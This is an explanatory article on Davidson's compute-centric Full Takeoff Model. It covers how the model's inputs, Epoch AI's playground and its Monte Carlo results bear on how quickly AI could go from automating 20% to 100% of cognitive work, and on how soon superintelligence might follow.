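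The penalty makes progress respond more slowly when spending speeds up, but it doesn't change the rate progress eventually reaches at a given rate of spending growth. If hardware spending growth rises from 5% to 17%, FLOP per dollar grows at an average of about 35% over the next eight years with the penalty and 40% without it. The eventual rate stays the same because Davidson fits the returns to research, r, to past progress. If each year's extra effort counted for less than he had assumed, the returns must have been higher to produce the same progress, and the two changes cancel out.

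The same exponent gives fast AI researchers an advantage. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person can do 1,000 years of work in one year without duplication, while 1,000 people working side by side for a year achieve only 1,000^(2/3), or 100, years' worth. The AI is therefore 10 times as productive as the 1,000 people. Davidson multiplies this 10 by 3 for needing no sleep or leisure and by 2 for better motivation to estimate that an AGI is worth 60 human researchers.

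A better chip design has no effect until someone manufactures the chips, which may first require new equipment or a new factory, whereas a better algorithm can run on every existing chip straight away. The simulation can therefore include a delay between chip research and the start of production. It also tracks the world's whole stock of chips, because one year's production is only part of the total.

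Suppose the computing capacity of each year's new chips has long grown at 30% a year and then starts growing at 60%. The total stock still grows at 30% at first and gradually approaches 60%. It ends up half as large as it would have been if its growth had doubled immediately. This difference of 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) equals about nine months of progress at the toy model's slower pace. The equation for the stock doesn't account for old chips being retired, but this matters little because, at 60% growth, chips more than five years old supply only about 5% of its capacity.

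**Physical limits.** The simulation lowers r by an equal amount for each OOM of hardware improvement, so that r reaches zero at the physical limit. If r starts at 2 and the limit is 6 OOMs away, r falls to 1 after 3 OOMs. Davidson treats software the same way. He reports that the hardware limit has little effect on the results if it is at least 1e25 operations per dollar. A rented A100 performs about 4e17 operations per dollar.

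### The best-guess run up to 20% automation

Davidson's best-guess run uses his preferred value for every input, and anyone can repeat it with the public code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*. In this run, AI becomes able to automate all cognitive tasks in 2044. Takeoff lasts about five years, so AI must become able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks in about 2039.

These dates imply that effective compute grows nearly twice as fast after the 20% system as before it. Reaching that system takes 7.5 OOMs of growth from the 2022 level, which takes about 17 years at an average of 0.44 OOMs a year. The last 4 OOMs take five years, at an average of 0.8 OOMs a year.

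Wake-up, at 6% of tasks, comes shortly before the 20% mark. If the share of tasks rises by 20 percentage points with each OOM, the two points are only 0.7 OOMs apart, which is about a year's growth at the pace the toy model predicts just after wake-up. Hardware research therefore grows at only 4% a year for most of the 17 years.

### Why takeoff would last twelve years without AI's help

When Davidson turns automation off, takeoff in the best-guess run lasts about 12 years, compared with 8 in the toy model. The simulation includes several delays that the toy model leaves out, and we can roughly estimate how much time some of them add.

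In the toy model, wake-up and takeoff begin together, so all the growth in the largest run's share of chips happens during takeoff. In the simulation, that share has already been growing for about a year when takeoff begins. The earlier growth uses up 0.3 of the 1 OOM available, and chip production, hardware and software take about nine months to make up the difference. The slow response of the chip stock adds as much as nine more months, and the penalty for parallel research adds about five.

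Together these explain about two of the four extra years. Most of the rest probably comes from the delay before new chips go into production and from falling returns to research. For example, if the limit for hardware is 1e25 operations per dollar, the returns to hardware research, r, fall from 5.2 to about 3.8 after two orders of magnitude of progress. Hardware then improves over 25% more slowly for the same growth in research, and software slows in the same way.

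### Why automation cuts this to five years

Without AI's help, each of the 4 OOMs takes about three years, so takeoff lasts about 12 years. With automation turned on, it lasts about 5. Davidson calls this a speed-up of about 2.5 times and notes that a very simple model gives a similar result. The lower bound from the CES model is enough to show why. When AI does a share x of the tasks, the same progress takes at most 1 − x times as long.

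| Share of tasks AI can do | Years without AI's help | Average share left to people | Years with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 40% to 60% | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 60% to 80% | 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| 80% to 100% | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |
| Total | 12 | 40% | 4.8 |

The close match with Davidson's result is partly luck. The calculation assumes that AI only just replaces the people who did its tasks. AI would probably be far more plentiful than that, so this assumption makes the estimate too slow. The calculation also applies the full speed-up to everything, including building chip factories, and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. Both simplifications make the estimate too fast.

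The table also shows that takeoff is likely to be uneven. AI takes 3.6 years to go from doing 20% of tasks to 60%, but only 1.2 years to go from 60% to 100%. Anyone who judged the pace from the first two years would greatly overestimate the time left.

Software contributes most of the acceleration. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* break down the growth of effective compute before and during takeoff:

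| Source of growth, in OOMs a year | Last decade | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper computation | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Spending contributes less than before because budgets and chip supply start to limit it. Algorithms contribute twice as much because AI speeds up the research and the results can be used immediately. These figures describe a takeoff that crosses 3.5 OOMs in about three years, which is faster than the best-guess run. Past algorithmic progress is also 0.4 OOMs a year in these figures, more than three times the 0.12 that Davidson assumes in the simulation. The totals therefore don't apply to the best-guess run, but the shift from spending to software should.

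### What happens once AI does all the research

Near the end of the best-guess run, the line for software on Davidson's graph becomes almost vertical. Software could keep accelerating with no additional chips only if r is above 1.

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the cumulative research on software. With an r of 1.25, software becomes 2^1.25, or 2.4, times as efficient, so the same chips can now run 2,400 researchers. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, but 2.4 times as many researchers finish it in only ten months. Each further doubling is quicker. If r were 0.8, the chips could run only 1,740 researchers after the first year. The second doubling would take about 14 months, and progress would slow unless the supply of chips grew.

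Davidson's best guess for r is only a little above 1, the threshold for runaway software growth, and his range of 0.8 to 5 includes values on both sides of it. Because r also falls as software approaches its limit, it could drop below 1 before AI takes over the research. A shortage of computation for experiments could also slow progress. In the simulation, though, software is nearly always doubling in under six months by the time AGI arrives, even when r is too low for runaway growth, because the supply of computation is growing quickly too.

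### Thinking for longer instead of training more

In the simulation as described so far, AI can't perform a task until the largest training run is big enough. But a trained model can often do better if it uses more computation on each problem, for example by writing many answers and submitting the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI experiment with maths problems in which generating 100 solutions and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

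A developer who generates 100 answers from a small model instead of training one 30 times larger saves between 1.5 and 3 OOMs of training computation for a modest increase in the computation needed to run the model. The large model takes about 30 times as much computation to run, so 100 answers from the small model take only about three times as much as one answer from the large one. Training the large model would take 30 times as much computation on the same data, or about 900 times as much if the data grew in proportion to the model.

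There would be plenty of computation to spend this way. A four-month training run of 1e34 effective FLOP uses enough chips to run about 100 billion AI systems at the running cost of an AGI. The run is 100 times too small to produce AGI. But if giving each system 100 times as much computation made up for this, the chips would do the work of 1 billion AGIs. Davidson also mentions a less favourable rate, at which a run 10 times too small needs 100 times as much thinking. The difference between the two rates grows quickly as the training run gets smaller:

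| Training run | Systems the same chips could run | AGIs' worth of work if each missing OOM costs 10 times the thinking | AGIs' worth of work if it costs 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e35 | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 1e34 | 100 billion | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 1e33 | 10 billion | 10 million | 10,000 |

At the better rate, a run of 1e34 could replace a large part of the world's mental work. Even at the worse rate, a run of 1e33 would supply tens of thousands of researchers, about as many as Davidson counts as working on the most advanced AI software. He estimates that the trade could reduce the training needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more. Including it in the simulation makes his best-guess date about five years earlier. The 2044 date appears to leave it out. If so, including it would move full automation to about 2039.

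Using extra runtime compute to make up for less training helps most when AGI requires a lot of compute to train, because the chips for a huge training run can also run a huge number of copies of the AI. This tradeoff therefore shortens long timelines more than short ones.

A single result on maths problems is weak support for a change of this size. Choosing the best of 100 answers works only if at least one is good and there is a way to recognise it. Recognising a good answer is much easier for a maths problem than for a business strategy, whose quality may take years to become clear. The result also doesn't show that going from 100 answers to 10,000 would help as much as going from one to 100. Some tasks may be beyond a smaller model, however long it thinks. Davidson allows for this by limiting how much training the simulation can replace with thinking.

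Reasoning models, which AI companies began releasing in 2024, make the general idea more plausible. They work through a problem at length before answering, and they do much better at maths and programming than earlier models that answered straight away. But this improvement doesn't measure the trade between thinking time and training, because developers also trained these models further in how to reason. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same trained model different amounts of time to think, then find how much more training a second model with fixed thinking time would need to match each result. The tests would also have to include work that is hard to check, since most of the tasks in Davidson's 100% are more like ordinary jobs than maths problems.

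## The public playground and how to use it

The tradeoff between training and thinking time is one of many assumptions in the Full Takeoff Model that readers can change. The playground, which is the main page of Epoch AI's website, runs the simulation with the values a visitor enters. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson introduces his long report as the explanation of this tool.

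### What the site contains

The playground has a form for the model's inputs, graphs of the most important variables and tables that summarise the results. Epoch AI also prepared four reports for visitors who don't want to run anything:

- The Monte Carlo analysis summarises 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs. Epoch AI recommends it as the best overview of what is plausible under the model.
- The aggressive Monte Carlo analysis does the same with a lower range for the compute that AGI requires.
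- The parameter importance analysis changes the inputs one at a time to see which matter most. Epoch AI calls it "superficial".
- The timelines analysis compares several scenarios side by side.

The last part of the site is the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which has a diagram of the simulation. Clicking on a box, such as "Hardware efficiency" or "Biggest training run", shows the equations for that part. The description also gives the reasons for each best-guess value, so users who doubt a default can check the reasoning before replacing it. Epoch AI wrote the description for people with some background in economics or mathematics and recommends Davidson's summary to anyone who only wants the conclusions.

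### Reading the main graph

The main graph shows how software, hardware and the other components of effective compute grow over time. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means a constant growth rate, and the components' rises add up to the rise in effective compute.

With the original settings, the first bend comes from a cap on the largest training run's share of the world's chips, not from AI's capabilities. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, the LessWrong post that put newer trends into the model, the run reaches that cap in about 2029. Its physical compute then grows only about 25% a year. Growth picks up again at wake-up and accelerates sharply once AI does most of the research.

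Close to AGI, the software line becomes almost vertical. In the post's updated run, software improves by 6 to 7 OOMs in the two years around full automation, doubling about every five weeks. Hardware efficiency improves by about 4 OOMs over the same two years. Together, these gains enlarge the biggest training run by about 10 OOMs, compared with 5 OOMs over the previous six years.

About three-quarters of this growth comes in the year after full automation, when takeoff as Davidson measures it is already over. The length of takeoff is the horizontal distance between the 20% and 100% marks, which the playground labels "mid rampup". Looking only at the vertical part of the line would make takeoff seem much shorter than it is in the model.

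The simulation is also least realistic in the vertical part. It includes a year's delay between designing a chip and producing it, but no delay for training and releasing a new AI system. The post's author thinks the model may recalculate the largest training run continuously, as if each run finished instantly. If software doubled every five weeks, it would become about 12 times better during a four-month run, so a developer would be using outdated methods long before the run ended. The hardware line's 10,000-fold improvement in two years is also hard to reconcile with the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. The steepness shows how strong the feedback has become inside the model, but it can't be used to predict progress in a particular month.

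### Changing the inputs

A sensible first step is to load the best-guess preset and note the years in which AI can automate 20% and 100% of tasks. These may differ from the years in Davidson's text. *Takeoff speeds update* gives about 2036 and 2040 for the original settings, but Davidson describes a best-guess run that reaches full automation in 2044. The most likely explanation is that the later default includes the tradeoff between training and thinking time, which makes AGI arrive earlier. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* reports that this tradeoff was turned off in an early version of the model.

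The AGI training requirement is the first parameter to adjust, because the results depend heavily on it and people disagree about it by many orders of magnitude. The effective FLOP gap usually needs to change with it. If a user lowers the requirement from 1e36 to 3e29 but leaves the gap at 10,000, the requirement for 20% automation falls to 3e25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The model would then imply that GPT-4 could readily automate about a fifth of the world's cognitive work. Narrowing the gap to 100 avoids this by raising the threshold to 3e27.

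One early user made both of these changes and also doubled the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5. In that run, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway growth began in mid-2028. The user had already expected roughly that date, but the match is weak evidence for it because the same beliefs had guided the choice of inputs.

After the requirement and the gap, the inputs most worth changing are the returns to software research and the growth of spending on it, because the evidence for Davidson's values was thin and newer estimates exist. It makes sense to keep the default for any input you have no opinion about. Some inputs matter less than you might expect. When *Takeoff speeds update* raised the growth rate of chip spending after wake-up from 19% to 40%, takeoff came only about four months sooner.

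Users need both dates, not just the year of AGI, to judge takeoff speed. If the requirement stays the same, a smaller gap shortens takeoff but delays AGI. A user who sees only that AGI has moved from 2040 to 2043 might wrongly conclude that takeoff had slowed.

**Base years.** The playground's requirement field takes FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Davidson's post uses 2020 as its base year, which makes little difference, but figures for more recent systems need to be converted. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 with about 3e25 physical FLOP, which *Takeoff speeds update* converts to about 5e26 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. A requirement based on the unconverted figure would be more than an order of magnitude too low.

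In Davidson's text, chip spending grows 22% a year after wake-up. The playground's field is for the growth rate of chip spending as a share of world output, and its default is 19%. Economic growth supplies the other 3%, so entering 22% would count it twice. The post also treats the playground's rates as ordinary annual growth, whereas Davidson's text uses instantaneous rates. If research inputs multiply by 2.4 each year, the post uses 1.4, or 140% annual growth. The equivalent instantaneous rate is 88%, and entering 0.88 would cut yearly software progress from threefold to about 2.2-fold.

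Davidson shaped the curve between training compute and automation so that AI passes through the low percentages quickly. By the post's reading, automating the first 5% of tasks takes only a fourfold increase in effective compute. As a result, AI systems in 2025 can do about 20% of AI research tasks in the post's updated run. The post's author dismisses this as an artefact of the curve and expects a smoother rise.

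In the model, AI starts doing a task almost as soon as it readily can, so the projected path of world output leaves out the roughly ten years Davidson expects adoption to take. The growth figures are better read as what AI could add if everyone adopted it immediately. Slow adoption inside laboratories would also affect takeoff, since AI can't speed up research it isn't used for, but Davidson expects laboratories to adopt it quickly.

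### The code and its spreadsheet

Running the code gives more control than using the website. Epoch AI published the code with the warning "Work in progress! I don't recommend looking at the code right now," but the instructions for running it are short. A user copies a spreadsheet of inputs, edits the copy, makes it public and runs a command that points to it.

The spreadsheet has a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value for each input. One command runs the model with each of these sets, and another runs it with each value of a single input while the rest stay at their best guesses. The sensitivity analysis repeats this for every input and ranks the inputs by how much takeoff length differs between their conservative and aggressive values. Another command produces nine scenarios by combining the three sets with short, medium and long timelines. In those scenarios, a separate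 sheet sets the training requirement and the gap together.

For the Monte Carlo analysis, the aggressive, best-guess and conservative values mark the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of each input's range. A run with every input at its aggressive value is not a 5th-percentile forecast, however. If two inputs are independent, the chance that both are at least that extreme is only 0.25%, and the model has many more than two inputs. Inputs may be related, and the spreadsheet has a tab for setting correlations between groups of them.

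### Runs with other people's values

*Takeoff speeds update* documents its changes most fully. It starts from late-2024 systems such as OpenAI's o1, which it estimates were worth about 1e27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. It combines these estimates with Davidson's curve, which has 6 OOMs between 1% and 100% automation, to calculate that full automation would take about 2e32 FLOP, nearly 4 OOMs below the default. It also raises the growth rates for training compute and for hardware and software research to match Epoch AI's newer data, but keeps the returns to software at 1.25.

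| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The faster growth rates bring full automation forward by more than five years if the requirement is 1e36, but by less than four if it is 2e32. Changing one input at a time would miss this difference, because each input's effect depends on the values of the others.

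The lower requirement is much less certain than the growth rates. Nobody had measured the 2.5% figure, and the author considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. The estimate also applies only to AI research, while the playground's field is for the whole economy, which Davidson assumes is harder to automate. So the requirement should probably be somewhat higher and the date somewhat later.

The author then found the playground unsuitable for precise measurements and fine adjustments, and used spreadsheets instead for the post's detailed scenarios, including a gradual slowdown in spending from 2025. The spreadsheets leave out most of the help that AI gives to research before full automation, which is the main thing the Full Takeoff Model adds to a trend line.

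Other people have used the prepared reports as a benchmark. In the comments on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a forecaster with a median requirement of about 1e32 FLOP gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030. Another commenter noted that the aggressive Monte Carlo analysis, with a median of 1e31 FLOP, gave about 28%, and asked where the forecaster disagreed with the model. One order of magnitude in the requirement seemed too small a difference to explain the gap. The figures weren't fully comparable, since the 28% was for AGI rather than transformative AI, but comparing them helped the two commenters narrow down what they had to discuss.

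In *AI Timelines*, Habryka, Cotra and colleagues (2023) debated when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Cotra's median was 13 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said 40. Kokotajlo said he mostly relied on Davidson's model for how much AI would speed up research before AGI. He guessed that research in the model would still accelerate rapidly if hardware and compute stopped improving. Readers could test a claim like this by changing the playground's inputs, but the dialogue doesn't report such a run or any values the participants had entered.

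Erdil had experimented with the model and with newer versions of his own. He said that if he fully trusted this kind of model, his forecast would be close to Cotra's. But he gave only a 50% chance that it captured all or most of the relevant considerations, and he expected AGI to take much longer if it didn't. Most of the gap between 13 and 40 years therefore came from doubt about the model itself, which no setting in the playground can represent. Changing the inputs shows what different beliefs about compute, research and spending imply if the equations are right, but it can't test the equations. A user who tries enough combinations can also get almost any date.

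The tool has also reached people who might not read the long report. Liu and Writer wrote a script based on the model for the YouTube channel Rational Animations. A later review of Davidson's post encouraged readers to try the playground, calling it "(unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

### Status in 2026

There is little sign that anyone still maintains the model. Epoch AI said in 2023 that it was actively developing it. By April 2026 the repository had 692 commits, but it still had no packaged release and still carried the warning about unfinished code. The mathematical description was still online that month. *Takeoff speeds update* had to enter Epoch AI's newer trends by hand in early 2025, which suggests that nobody had updated the defaults by then. Epoch AI has since built a playground for GATE, a newer model of AI and the economy. The older playground's defaults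 are best treated as estimates from 2022 and 2023, and at least the growth rates for software and training compute need replacing before its dates are used.

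## What the model predicted

Takeoff lasts about five years in the best-guess run. Davidson was unsure about almost every input, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, so the Monte Carlo analysis draws the inputs at random in each of its 10,000 runs. The median takeoff across those runs is about three years.

### How the inputs varied

According to Open Philanthropy's published summary, half of the draws for each input fall between a conservative value, which makes takeoff slower, and the best guess. The other half fall between the best guess and an aggressive value, which makes takeoff faster. Within each half the draws are log-uniform, so ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely. For the returns to software research, the three values are 0.8, 1.25 and 5, so a draw between 1.25 and 2.5 is as likely as one between 2.5 and 5.

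Under this method, no draw can fall outside the outer values. In its instructions for running the code, Epoch AI instead describes them as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would put one draw in ten outside them. Davidson's description is the better guide to the published results because he gives the exact shape of the distribution and mentions, as a drawback, that values never fall outside the range. Epoch AI may be describing another version of the sampling code. The difference is modest for software returns, where 90% of draws fall between 0.84 and 4.35 if the outer values are limits, and between 0.8 and 5 if they are percentiles.

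The AGI training requirement is the one exception. Davidson takes it from the Bio Anchors distribution but adds an order of magnitude (OOM), because Bio Anchors forecasts transformative AI and he assumes that AGI is harder to train. He also lowers the probability that AGI needs more computation than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

Some inputs are correlated. If spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on hardware research and training usually does too. Runs with a low training requirement tend to have a smaller effective FLOP gap and faster growth in spending, since budgets start from a lower base. Davidson suspects that he made the correlations too strong, which would make very short and very long takeoffs too common. The hard limits on each input have the opposite effect.

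### Why the median is three years instead of five

Some combinations of inputs contradict what people already knew about AI. Suppose a simulation samples a training requirement of 1e30 FLOP and a gap of 6 orders of magnitude. The 20% system would then need only 1e24 FLOP, less than the largest training run of 2022, so AI would already have been able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work.

Davidson rejects any draw that implies AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research (hardware and software research together). He then keeps the training requirement and redraws the other inputs until the draw no longer implies this. Draws are usually rejected because their gap is wide, so redrawing lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. At the pace of the best-guess run, crossing 3.3 OOMs takes about four years.

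The other year comes from AI research. In many runs, this research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI is already doing a large part of it when takeoff begins.

Davidson doesn't redraw the training requirement because Bio Anchors had already adjusted its distribution for the fact that AGI seemed far off in 2020, and he didn't want to count that evidence twice. But his own case for a slow takeoff includes the opposite argument, that someone who is confident the gap is wide should keep the gap and reject the low training requirements. That adjustment would lead to later AGI and a slower takeoff. The evidence about both the gap and the requirement is weak, and which one to adjust depends on which has the better evidence.

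### Takeoff lengths and dates

Davidson repeated the analysis with a median training requirement of about 1e31 FLOP, because many people consider 1e36 too high. The table shows the length of takeoff in years for both analyses, excluding runs in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100.

| Percentile | Economy, median 1e36 | AI research, median 1e36 | Economy, median 1e31 | AI research, median 1e31 |
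|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 28 | 30.7 | 20 | 24.2 |

(One passage in Davidson's summary gives 11 years for the 90th percentile in the economy, but his tables and the playground's both have 12.5.)

Takeoff, measured from 20% to 100% automation, takes longer in AI research than in the wider economy because AI research reaches 20% earlier. In the playground's Monte Carlo analysis, the median date at which AI can automate 20% of research is 2036.7, compared with 2038.3 for 20% of the economy. The 100% dates are only a few months apart. Measuring takeoff from the economy's 20% date therefore leaves out a slow early period when AI does not yet help researchers much.

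These are the years in which AI can first automate all cognitive tasks in the economy:

| Percentile | Median requirement 1e36 | Median requirement 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2030 | 2027 |
| 20% | 2033 | 2029 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2034 |
| 80% | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2055 |

Lowering the median requirement by 5 orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by nearly ten years and shortens the median takeoff in the economy from 2.9 years to 1.7. With the higher requirement, full automation arrives before 2100 in 89% of runs.

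The median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, but the median dates for 20% and 100% automation are five years apart. These figures differ because the two median dates come from different runs, and the dates include runs that never reach full automation this century. A minority of very long takeoffs raises the average length to 5.1 years.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median AGI date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. Those figures may come from an earlier set of runs, since the detailed tables agree with Davidson's published text.

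The playground gives a 74% probability of a slow takeoff under Christiano's doubling test, even though the median takeoff lasts less than three years. The economic measure that Davidson considered, the time for annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%, has a median of 2.4 years.

### The years just before full automation

Any start and end point for takeoff is somewhat arbitrary, so Davidson also looks at how fast things are changing a given number of years before full automation. These are the median doubling times, in years:

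| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Software | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Five years before full automation, chips and algorithms improve at about the pace Davidson measured for the recent past. Two years before, they improve about twice as fast, and one year before, software doubles in about ten weeks. Someone who watched only hardware and software would see little sign of takeoff until its last two or three years.

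World output gives an earlier signal in the table. A doubling time of 8.4 years means growth of about 8% a year, far above the usual 3%. But the simulation leaves out delays in adoption, so in practice this signal could come much later.

### Davidson's own probabilities

For his own forecast, Davidson adjusted the Monte Carlo results by eye to account for things the simulation leaves out. He warned that his probabilities were "still massively in flux".

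| Percentile | 3% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff in the economy, years | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Takeoff in AI research, years | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 25 |

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he made two main changes. He added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. The simulation can produce a very short takeoff when the gap is small, but it can't represent a sudden jump across a wide gap. He also lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30% in general, because laboratories would need time to start using AI in research, people would need time to change jobs, and developers would have to do laborious work that the simulation leaves out, such as gathering data.

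The changes nearly cancel at the median. Lengthening takeoff by 30% raises the median from 2.9 years to 3.8, and the extra weight on very short takeoffs brings it back to about 3. The changes also widen the range at both ends, so Davidson's forecast is less certain than the simulation's.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson puts the probability of a takeoff under one year at about 25% overall and about 15% if progress is continuous, so most of his probability for such a short takeoff doesn't depend on a jump. He added the other 10 points for the possibility of a jump, though he finds the specific arguments for one unconvincing. He gives about 6% to a large discontinuity around human level, which he defines as more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate happening at once, so smaller jumps would have to account for part of the 10 points.

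Davidson also made adjusted forecasts for a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP. The probability that takeoff takes less than one year then rises to about 40%, and the probability that it takes less than three years rises to about 70%.

These figures account for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as holding back a system for more than six months because of catastrophic risk. If governments or companies made such an effort, the predicted times would be longer.

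### Which inputs matter most

To find out which inputs have the largest effect on takeoff speed, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value and held the others fixed. He ranked them as follows:

1. the AGI training requirement
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the penalty for doing research in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
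6. how strongly the tasks that people still do hold back research
7. how much extra thinking time can reduce the training that full automation requires

The training requirement and the gap determine how far AI has to progress. Most of the other inputs affect how much faster progress becomes once AI helps with research. The parallel-research penalty is one of the more important inputs because automation can increase research effort enormously in a short time. A 100-fold increase in effort raises effective research about 22-fold if the penalty's exponent is two-thirds, Davidson's best guess, but only 10-fold if it is one-half.

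The growth rates of human spending don't appear in the list, although Davidson spent much of his report estimating them. Spending drives most of the progress before AI can do much research, but automation matters more during takeoff. Each growth rate also contributes only part of the growth in effective compute, so changing one alone has a limited effect. This ranking changes them one at a time, while the Monte Carlo analysis uses correlations to move them together.

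An input's rank also depends on how wide a range Davidson gave it. The training requirement ranks first partly because his range for it spans so many orders of magnitude. If researchers narrowed that range, the requirement would fall in the ranking, even though the simulation would respond to it in the same way as before.

### Why AGI that is easier to build brings a faster takeoff

A low training requirement for AGI limits how wide the gap can be, because the gap must be smaller than the increase in training compute from the largest run of 2022 to AGI. That increase is 11.5 OOMs if AGI takes 1e36 FLOP, but only 4.5 OOMs if it takes 1e29.

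Developers would also cross the gap faster if AGI is easy to build, because AI would reach the 20% mark early, while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. Raising that share could then be enough to cross most of a small gap. Davidson names this combination, along with heavy automation of research before takeoff starts, as the main reason some runs of the model have a takeoff of less than a year.

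The inputs to the Monte Carlo analysis link low requirements to small gaps and fast growth in spending, so easy AGI and fast takeoff would appear together in the results to some extent even without the competition for chips. The upper limit on the gap is the strongest part of the argument because it follows from the definitions and from what AI could do in 2022.

The same reasoning makes a very slow takeoff hard to get. For decades to pass between the 20% system and AGI, training runs would have to grow too slowly to reach AGI sooner, even with AI generating tens of trillions of dollars a year in value and helping with research. That is plausible only if AGI requires an enormous amount of training compute. In experiments with the model, Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years with a requirement below about 1e38 FLOP.

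### Why a slower takeoff can bring AGI sooner

If the training requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner. This is because the 20% system arrives years earlier, so it starts speeding up research and attracting investment earlier.

Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years, with the requirement fixed, delays full automation by about three years, so 20% automation must come about five years later. In the best-guess run, this would move 20% automation from 2039 to 2044 and full automation from 2044 to 2047.

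The effect also appears when Davidson compares his dates with those from Bio Anchors, which has no help from AI before its threshold. The fourth column follows from the first two, and the last is the difference between the dates. (Davidson's own table prints 8 years in the bottom row, which doesn't match the two dates beside it.)

| AGI training requirement | Gap, OOMs | Bio Anchors date | 20% system needs | Full Takeoff Model date | Years earlier |
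|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 FLOP | 3 | 2043 | 1e30 FLOP | 2038 | 5 |
| 1e36 FLOP | 4 | 2050 | 1e32 FLOP | 2044 | 6 |
| 1e39 FLOP | 6 | 2062 | 1e33 FLOP | 2050 | 12 |

AGI's training requirement is a million times higher in the bottom row than in the top row. This delays the Bio Anchors date by 19 years but Davidson's by only 12. The difference is mainly because Davidson pairs high requirements with wide gaps, so the requirement for the 20% system rises only a thousandfold. If he had kept the gap at 3 OOMs in every row, useful AI would arrive much later in the bottom row and his date would be closer to the Bio Anchors date.

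For a requirement of 1e36, Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to help from AI before AGI and about two to faster growth in spending on training. Other changes delay AGI and offset some of this. The comparison understates the difference because the Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, which Davidson assumes needs a tenth of the training compute that AGI does. In the table, a tenfold increase in the requirement adds two to four years to the Bio Anchors date.

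This result raised Davidson's probability of AGI by 2060. Even if AGI is extremely hard to train, AI that adds trillions of dollars to the economy or noticeably speeds up research may be much easier. If that AI arrives by about 2040, it could bring AGI within another two decades. He concludes that AGI will probably arrive by 2060 unless its training requirement is very high and the gap is narrow. Poor returns to research could also delay AGI, as could AI that is valuable in the economy but of little use to researchers.

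### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson defines superintelligence as AI that far surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks. He thinks it would probably follow AGI within a year unless developers deliberately slowed down.

Davidson's argument starts from how fast software improves with human researchers alone, doubling about once a year according to Open Philanthropy's summary. By the time developers have trained AGI, they should be able to run enough copies to increase the labour going into software research more than tenfold, even before counting each copy's advantages over a person. Davidson concludes that the first doubling of software after AGI would take a month or less.

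What happens next depends on the returns to software research, r. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, research effort is then

E = c × A,

where c is the stock of computation and A is the efficiency of the AI systems running on it. Better software thus increases research effort in direct proportion. Combining this with the semi-endogenous growth model gives

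growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r).

The exponent is positive only if r is above 1. A positive exponent means that software can keep accelerating without additional chips, and in the equation A becomes infinite in a finite time. Davidson calls this a "software-only singularity".

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. With a first doubling of one month, the equation gives these results:

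| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 34% less | 3 months |
| 1.25 | 13% less | 6 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 19% more | 25 months |
| 0.6 | 59% more | 14 years |

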